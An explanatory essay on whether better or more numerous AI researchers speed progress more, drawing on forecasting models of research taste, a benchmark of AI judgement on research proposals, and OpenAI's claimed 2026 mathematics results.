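The interviewers varied the number and speed of researchers together and did not vary their ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of each separately for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. For ability, they surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 6.25 times. Better experiment selection alone accounted for a 3.25-fold speedup.

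A real company already has a mixture of people, so raising everyone to the top would help it less than it would help an all-median company. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it would bring half the gain on a multiplicative scale, which is a factor of 2.5 instead of 6.25 (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). The 2.5 is therefore their inference, not an answer anyone gave. The table shows how they combined it with their other estimates.

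| Change to the laboratory | Effect on the pace of software progress | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | × 7 | Informal polls about computing power |
| 30 times as many researchers | × 3 | Their own judgement |
| Everyone is as good as the best | × 2.5 | The survey of eight |
| Researchers are near-identical copies | × 0.25 to 0.95 | A "wild" guess |

Together these give a pace about 26 times as fast, with a range from 8 to 139. Working 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by only 7 because researchers then have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having only a tenth of their computing power would slow them to 60 percent of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for frontier laboratories, whose work needs more chips, and to about 22 percent for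 a thirtieth of the computing power, and 30 times 22 percent is roughly 7.

By these numbers, if 30 times as many researchers triple the pace, the parallel exponent is about 0.32, and matching an all-best laboratory would take about 290 times as many median researchers. Making up for lower quality with computing power may also take a lot of it. In a separate online poll, 185 people estimated how much faster they would work with ten times as much computing power, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times. Even at 2 times, matching the 3.25-fold gain from taste would take about 50 times as much computing power. In Epoch AI's example, by contrast, 50 percent more chips bring 50 percent more insights.

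The figures suggest that quality is expensive to replace, as the cost claim says, but the evidence behind them is thin. The eight respondents were guessing about hypothetical companies, and they may have credited good taste for the success of colleagues who had more chips. But they were also comparing the best people with colleagues who had already been hired by OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher there has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, as much taste as the median AI researcher in the world. If so, the best researchers would have about 10 to 33 times as much taste as a more typical researcher.

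Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried combining every way in which AI researchers might speed up the work. They got a speedup of 417 times, which they considered too high. Similarly, the estimates Forethought's interviewees gave for separate improvements multiplied to about 14, far above the 5 they gave for the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland's rejected calculation included a gain of 2 to 8 times from the better taste that comes with more researchers, and 1.5 to 5 times from the better taste that comes with higher-quality researchers. A thousand copies of an AI researcher might choose experiments better than one copy because they can spend much longer thinking about each choice.

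Slow steps limit the gains from taste less than the gains from speed. If building experiments takes half of researchers' time and nobody can speed it up, making everything else instantaneous would only double the pace. Choosing experiments that are three times as valuable would triple progress without making any step faster. Benjamin Jones's model leaves out this kind of improvement.

### A model driven by taste

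In December 2025 the same forecasters released a new model. Davidson and Houlden turn better researchers into extra copies, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives taste a term of its own:

rate of software improvement = software^(1−β) · taste · experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, with diminishing returns to both. β has the same role as in Davidson and Houlden's equation.

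The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.7, so the same experiments bring 3.7 times as much progress. Each SD in between multiplies taste by about 1.5. This happens to match Davidson's illustration, in which one SD of researcher productivity speeds up progress 1.5 times.

The model extends the same curve beyond the human range. A reader calculated that someone 9 SDs above the median would have about 50 times the median taste, since 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7 is about 50. The model's own figure would be lower, because the model also caps taste and flattens the curve as it approaches the cap.

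Better taste leads to better software, which makes AI systems more capable and gives them better taste in turn. In what the forecasters call a taste-only singularity, this loop speeds up by itself, without more chips or better coding. Whether it happens depends on two rates. Write *m* for the number of times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles once. With everything else fixed, the loop speeds up if

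m > β

In the median case, *m* is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. Taste therefore doubles each time software becomes about 16 times as efficient. Over the same stretch, ideas become harder to find, and an equal percentage improvement in software takes 2.4 times as much research effort. Doubled taste doesn't fully offset this, so each doubling of taste takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. If taste doubled after only an eightfold improvement in software, the effort needed would rise 1.9 times, and each doubling of taste would take about 4 percent less time than the one before.

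The outcome therefore depends on a fairly small difference between two uncertain numbers. The loop speeds up in 38 percent of the model's simulations. In the forecasters' earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the previous one. They attribute most of the change to the fact that they now estimate AI systems will gain taste more slowly. They had no long record of AI taste, so they looked at how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on other tasks.

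### Readers' objections

The reader who calculated the 50-fold figure didn't know whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. One of the forecasters replied that the curve is meant to be a good approximation around the human range, and cited a survey of 12 people. Their answers can be used to compare the gain per SD between the median researcher and the top one with the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio of these gains is 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a field of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

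That is some reason to think that the benefits of taste don't fade near the top of the human range, though the forecaster advised taking it with "a huge grain of salt". It isn't evidence about researchers 9 SDs above the median, because the 12 people could only compare colleagues they had worked with, none of whom was that far above the median.

The same reader questioned the model's use of the average taste of a company's researchers, which means that one brilliant person among 300 median ones hardly changes the result. In a real laboratory, that person might decide what all the others work on. If a company of 301 gave its best researcher, with a taste of 3.7, the final say over every experiment, its effective taste might be close to 3.7, while the average is 1.01. The forecaster agreed that an average might be the wrong choice and said the team had meant to change it but ran out of time.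 A company may therefore need only one brilliant researcher, if its leaders can recognise her and she has enough ordinary colleagues to carry out her plans.

Another reader objected to treating taste as a general ability. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative. People learn these rules by seeing how experiments turn out, and the rules go out of date. Someone who knows which changes help a small model may have to start guessing again when models become a thousand times larger. Reading every textbook would give an AI system a good start but wouldn't keep its taste current.

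If that reader is right, a company whose researchers have good taste still can't cut back on experiments, because even a superb researcher would gradually lose her lead if she had too few results to learn from. A thousand copies that shared all their results might improve their taste faster than four better researchers with fewer results. But better researchers may also learn more from each result, in which case the four could stay ahead with the same chips.

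The supply of experiments is also less fixed than the model suggests. A third reader pointed out that Anthropic uses many of its chips to serve millions of customers and asked whether it could move some of them to research. In Epoch AI's example, doubling the chips for experiments would raise a very good researcher's insights from two to four per batch, more than the superstar gets. The company would give up some revenue but save a superstar's salary. Better researchers may also change the supply, for example by finding ways to learn the same thing from a smaller training run. The surveys behind the model were only about people, and the forecaster agreed that AI workers should ideally have different penalties for working in parallel.

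### Measuring taste in AI systems

Another reader of the AI Futures model cited three earlier studies to argue that AI models about a year old already had roughly the research taste of a doctoral student at a top university. A more recent test had less favorable results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would have agreed on 77 percent.

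Getting researchers to agree even that often took some effort. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, estimated agreement was only 53 percent. It rose to 68 percent for opinions that researchers still held strongly afterwards, and to 77 percent once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Some of the early disagreement came from misreadings, and some from different views of whether a technique would work.

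The models' scores are hard to tell apart from guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would get at least 55 of the 92 right about 4 percent of the time, so if twenty models guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60 percent about half the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it.

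The low scores are a reason to doubt that coding skill brings research taste with it. They are weaker evidence about algorithmic insights, since the proposals concerned AI safety, where success is often hard to measure. The test also leaves out most of what a researcher with good taste does, because the models didn't have to think of a proposal, change it when the first results were disappointing, or decide what to try next.

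Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, either, so the answer marked correct is whichever one the researchers preferred. A model with much better taste than theirs would lose marks whenever it rightly disagreed with them. Another possible test is to ask models which of two published papers gained citations faster. That would score them on a later outcome, but citations also depend on the researchers' fame and the topic's popularity, and the test would omit unpublished failures.

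Running the experiments would avoid these problems. Each model could get the same chips, the same coding assistant and the same goal, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and be scored on the improvement that held up in a rerun. METR's nanoGPT test came close to this, and GPT-5.5 kept adjusting the same few settings, which looks like a shortage of taste. But METR didn't test teams. If teams had the same chips, and a thousand copies of a weaker model got no further than ten copies but four copies of a stronger model did, the experimenters would know that the weaker model lacked taste, not labour. They could then give the weaker team more chips, a little at a time, to find out how much computing power it takes to make up the difference.

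## What superhuman AI researchers might find

The best AI systems still seem to judge research proposals less well than experienced researchers do, so nobody has yet seen an AI researcher with better taste than every human. Some people expect such systems to find algorithms that no human team would have reached. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Valuable AI algorithms remain that people are very unlikely to find.
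2. Finding these algorithms takes thought more than testing.
3. AI systems will have the abilities that this kind of thought requires.
4. The first system at each new level of ability will find many ideas that nobody has touched.

Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, independently of the others, should give all four together only 24 percent.

### Room for better algorithms

The human brain is good evidence that better ways of learning exist. By the age of 20, a person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while companies train language models on trillions. The comparison is loose, because people also learn from sight and touch, and evolution gave them a head start. But the brain's example doesn't show that human researchers can't find its method, and they may work it out next year.

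A sceptic could argue that past progress owed less to clever algorithms than it seems. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer model designs with the gains from newer training text. The older text came from web pages that Reddit users had liked, while the newer text comes from the whole web after much more careful filtering. Better text produced most of the gains, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less. If cleaning up text does explain most of the gains, a thousand copies of a competent AI could keep making progress, and there may be no store of undiscovered algorithms for smarter researchers to find.

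But better text can itself come from a new idea, such as using an AI model to predict which pages will improve another model, as one modern filter does.

Some of the most studied algorithms in computer science also seem to have had room for improvement. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists an unreleased OpenAI model's claimed results from October, including a faster way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. With the school method, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 8. Volker Strassen cut this to 7 in 1969, and the new method would cut it to about 4.8. That may not help AI companies, because such methods often require so much extra work that they are faster only on grids too big for any computer.

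OpenAI later claimed to have found an algorithm that computer scientists had long assumed couldn't exist. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is roughly that, in the hardest cases of a certain logic puzzle, each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the company announced a method that beats this limit, with a machine-checked proof in Lean. The reviewers include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. If the result holds, people missed a remarkable algorithm. That wouldn't show they were unable to find it, since they may have missed it partly because few of them were looking.

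### A few large ideas

The second premise would be more plausible if most progress came from a few deep ideas instead of thousands of small adjustments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models to measure how much each contributed. They also trained old and new designs at several sizes to see whether the efficiency gap between them grew with size. The table shows the efficiency gains they estimate at the amount of computing power a leading model used in 2023.

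| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From networks that read word by word to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained. Most of the smaller changes each produced a gain of less than 1.5 times.

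These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while leading models in 2023 had hundreds of billions. A small error in how fast the gap grows would change the figure of 352 a lot. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a few ideas that work well at large scale as one possible explanation of the gains, alongside better data.

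Even if the figures are right, they also support the opposite of the second premise. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as models improved. Someone who tried it only on a tiny model would have seen a useful gain but no sign of a major breakthrough. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better. Nobody could recognise such an algorithm without either an expensive test or a theory that doesn't exist yet.

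Research on how to balance model size and training text suggests that careful thought can replace some experiments. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised companies to spend extra computing power mostly on larger models. Two years later, another team found that the amount of text should grow as fast as model size. Others traced the first study's mistake to its small models, parameters it hadn't counted, and a setting it had kept fixed. A sharper reader might have noticed some of these problems in 2020 without training a large model. But a company that hires a few brilliant AI researchers would still have to give them chips for the remaining experiments.

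### Humans and chimpanzees

Supporters of the third premise, which is about ability, often point to the evolution of human brains from those of apes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If a fairly modest change made that much difference, another might put AI systems as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

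Culture could instead explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. There are many more humans, and they can use language to pass on what they learn. A human who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't reach the Moon either. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, and AI systems can't gain the same benefit by crossing it again.

Yudkowsky doubts that sharing is enough. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also suggests that humans may be barely past the threshold. Einstein couldn't copy himself a thousand times or give the copies his skills, but an AI system might do both. Yudkowsky then considers the reply that the first small amount of sharing may bring most of the benefit.

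A simple model shows why it is hard to say who is right. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share *s* of everything it knows. Its knowledge eventually settles at:

1 / (1 − s)

The total is 1 if nothing survives, 2 if half survives, and 100 if 99 percent survives. Most of the benefit then comes from nearly perfect sharing, and AI systems could gain enormously. But if no mind can use more than 10 units, sharing more than 90 percent adds nothing, and further gains would require a better mind.

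The comparison with chimpanzees is a good reason to think that numbers can't always make up for ability. But it is a poor guide to what lies above human ability, because it rests on one gap between two species, and the chimpanzees with linked brains are imaginary. Yudkowsky says that claims about such thresholds are hard to test against historical growth, but he finds it implausible that "all the big thresholds are already in our past". If sharing matters more than individual brains, as the cultural explanation holds, a company choosing between AI researchers should buy the thousand competent copies and connect them well.

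AI systems might also stop improving before they reach the abilities that matter. Researchers at METR list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the possible reasons, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not prevent it.

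### Whether the first arrival finds a windfall

The fourth premise is that ideas only a new kind of mind finds easy will still be undiscovered when that mind arrives. A reader made this point against Davidson and Houlden's model.

However, companies release new AI models so often that each one may be only slightly better than the last. In the apple-picking model, a robot that reaches ten percentage points higher than the last finds a tenth of the tree untouched. If ten companies instead each release a robot that reaches one point higher than the last, each robot finds only a hundredth untouched. This is a good objection to the claim that one system will have many new discoveries to itself. It matters less for what the field discovers, because the robots pick the same tenth of the tree either way.

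Rivals can also announce related results at nearly the same time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down. The night before, according to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced that he and Levent Alpöge had settled a question that many saw as a step towards it. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted their method.

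### Three possible ways past human limits

What follows is conjecture, since nobody has seen a superhuman AI researcher at work.

Superhuman AI researchers might connect ideas from across a whole literature. Suppose there are a million relevant papers and 10,000 human researchers, each of whom has read 9,000 papers chosen at random, or about one every working day for 36 years. The chance that at least one researcher has read both papers in a given pair is 56 percent. For three given papers the chance is 0.7 percent, and for four it is 0.007 percent. The group can therefore cover many of the links between two papers, but very few that need three or more. With a million researchers, the chance for three papers would rise to 52 percent.

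A single AI system could in principle absorb all the papers. It would still need taste, because a million papers contain about 170 quadrillion sets of three, far too many to examine one at a time. Real researchers also specialise and talk to each other, so the figures are only a rough guide.

Superhuman AI researchers might also find designs that are too complicated for a person to keep in mind. Engineers deal with complexity by dividing a system into parts and thinking about each separately. This works badly if every part affects every other. A training method with 20 choices and two options for each has more than a million versions. Changing one choice at a time takes only 20 tests, but misses any combination that works only as a whole. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes in small models and found that the interactions between them matter. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold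 total gain, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. An AI system that could reason about the whole design at once might predict which changes would strengthen or weaken each other.

The third possibility is a theory good enough to replace trial runs. Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before they build it. AI researchers have rules for how performance grows with model size, but they can rarely predict what a new design will do before they train it. A theory that predicted this would save most of the computing power that laboratories spend on failed experiments. It might also reveal the algorithms that look bad in small models. Human researchers could find such a theory too, and ordinary researchers could then use it.

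### Shallow and deep discoveries

The discoveries AI systems have already made give some indication of what superhuman AI researchers might find. A discovery is shallow if it adjusts settings or applies a familiar trick, and deep if it introduces a method that works on other problems and that others build on.

Muon, a new way of updating a network's parameters during training, is an example of a deep discovery by human AI researchers. In October 2024 it cut the record in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Other developers then used it to train much larger models, including one with a trillion parameters. By contrast, Cunningham and Shetty describe two AI contributions to the same contest that each saved about 1 percent, one by replacing slow loops with faster library code and the other by merging two operations on the chip.

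They also describe AlphaEvolve, a system Google announced in 2025. It uses Gemini models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that work best. One of its programs made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. Another recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power by scheduling jobs better. Both improvements are valuable but look fairly shallow, because they made existing systems run better without changing how AI models learn. More engineers would probably have found similar savings, at a higher price.

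In March 2026, Karpathy's autoresearch agent spent about two days trying to make a small language model train faster. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11 percent. Most of the changes adjusted constants, and one picked a different random seed. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but said they were not "novel, ground-breaking" research. A person testing 20 changes a day could have tried 700 in 35 working days, so more human effort would almost certainly have been enough to find them.

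### OpenAI's October proofs

The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are much harder to dismiss as shallow. The company had given its unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of these and special cases for another 27 percent. Only 21 percent are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. Most of the rest are general proofs.

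How OpenAI says it produced these results bears on the choice between better researchers and more of them. It used 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof in September, which took about 88 hours according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If all the agents worked throughout, that is 440 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. If that is accurate, the October results owe more to the quality of the agents than to their number. But in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases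 the model.

The most impressive result concerns the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function that governs the spacing of the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians knew that these zeros lie within a strip around the line, but could exclude only a thin sliver at its edges. The model's proof excludes a quarter of the strip, and someone outside OpenAI has rerun the accompanying Lean proof. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", the full hypothesis.

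The manuscript presents its main step as making two existing methods compatible, so the result may be an early example of linking ideas that people already had. OpenAI says the result didn't come from its usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more than three hours of computing. Alpöge and Claude's November proof of the full hypothesis would go further if it passes review.

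Another proof by the model would show that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had left this question open since they solved its whole-number version in 1970. They had got stuck trying to describe the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, which the model's proof avoids. This approach looks deep, but the proof depends on two other new results that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed by 10 October.

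### What outsiders have checked

Only 42 percent of the 372 groups of results came with a complete Lean proof. A program can check that such a proof follows from its starting point, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the October release, nobody had yet done this for the release as a whole. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

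Engadget says the advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group hasn't endorsed them.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues studied the earlier Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean version doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

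Checking a proof is also easier than understanding it. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the model's proof so unclear that she compared it to something written on psychedelics. Her difficulty could be due to bad writing just as easily as to ideas that people can't grasp. Other researchers have already built on the result about prime numbers, which suggests that at least some of the new mathematics is usable.

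### Whether more mathematicians would have been enough

For many of the October results, nobody knows whether more human effort would have produced the same proof. Even if 100 experts had worked on a problem for 20 years without solving it, a thousand might have solved it in another two years, and most open problems have never had that many people working on them.

Some human researchers were making progress on these problems too. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The evidence of human progress is even stronger for Navier–Stokes, because two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach that OpenAI's agents used. People might well have solved that problem within a few years.

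The result about prime numbers is a better candidate for something that ordinary effort would have missed, because able mathematicians had studied the question for more than 150 years. But we can't tell from the evidence whether people could never have found the idea or would only have needed a great deal more work. Success in mathematics is also weaker evidence about algorithms whose value shows only at great scale, because a researcher can test a mathematical argument without training an AI model.

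### Experiments with many weaker agents and a few stronger ones

OpenAI's October problems would make a good test of how many weaker agents it takes to match a stronger one. About 156 of the 372 groups of results have complete Lean proofs, so a program could mark most attempts. Researchers could give GPT-6 Astra 100 attempts at each of these 156, without web access. Astra came out before the proofs did, so it shouldn't have seen them in training. At up to $300 per attempt, the test would cost at most $4.7 million. It would be much larger than the test on Erdős's conjectures, in which the weaker models got only one attempt each.

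The unreleased model should also attempt the problems again, because OpenAI published only the successes and some may have been lucky. In the extreme case, each of the 4,000 problems had the same 9.3 percent chance of ending up among the 372, and a second run would solve only about 35 of the 372. Without a second run, Astra's failures would make the gap between the models look larger than it is. METR has asked AI companies to release more data about how AI affects their research, and OpenAI could start with the number of attempts it made at each problem.

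Researchers could test AI agents on a discovery in AI algorithms that the agents don't know about. A company could train a weaker and a stronger model on text from before October 2024, when the Muon optimizer appeared. It would then give the speedrun program from that time to a thousand copies of the weaker model and four copies of the stronger one, with the same number of chips for each team. If neither team found anything as good as Muon, the reason couldn't be that there were no good ideas to find. Training a powerful new model on old text would be expensive. A cheaper version could use existing models, but it would need human researchers who had just found a deep improvement and were willing to keep it secret for a few months while the models looked for it.

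Researchers could also test whether thinking can replace large experiments. Each team would get a list of 20 proposed changes and enough chips to train small models, and would predict which changes help a model a hundred times as large. The experimenters would then train the large models and score the predictions. If each of a thousand weaker copies were right 55 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 99.9 percent of the time. If the copies all made the same mistakes, the vote would be right only 55 percent of the time, and four stronger researchers who were right 70 percent of the time could beat it.
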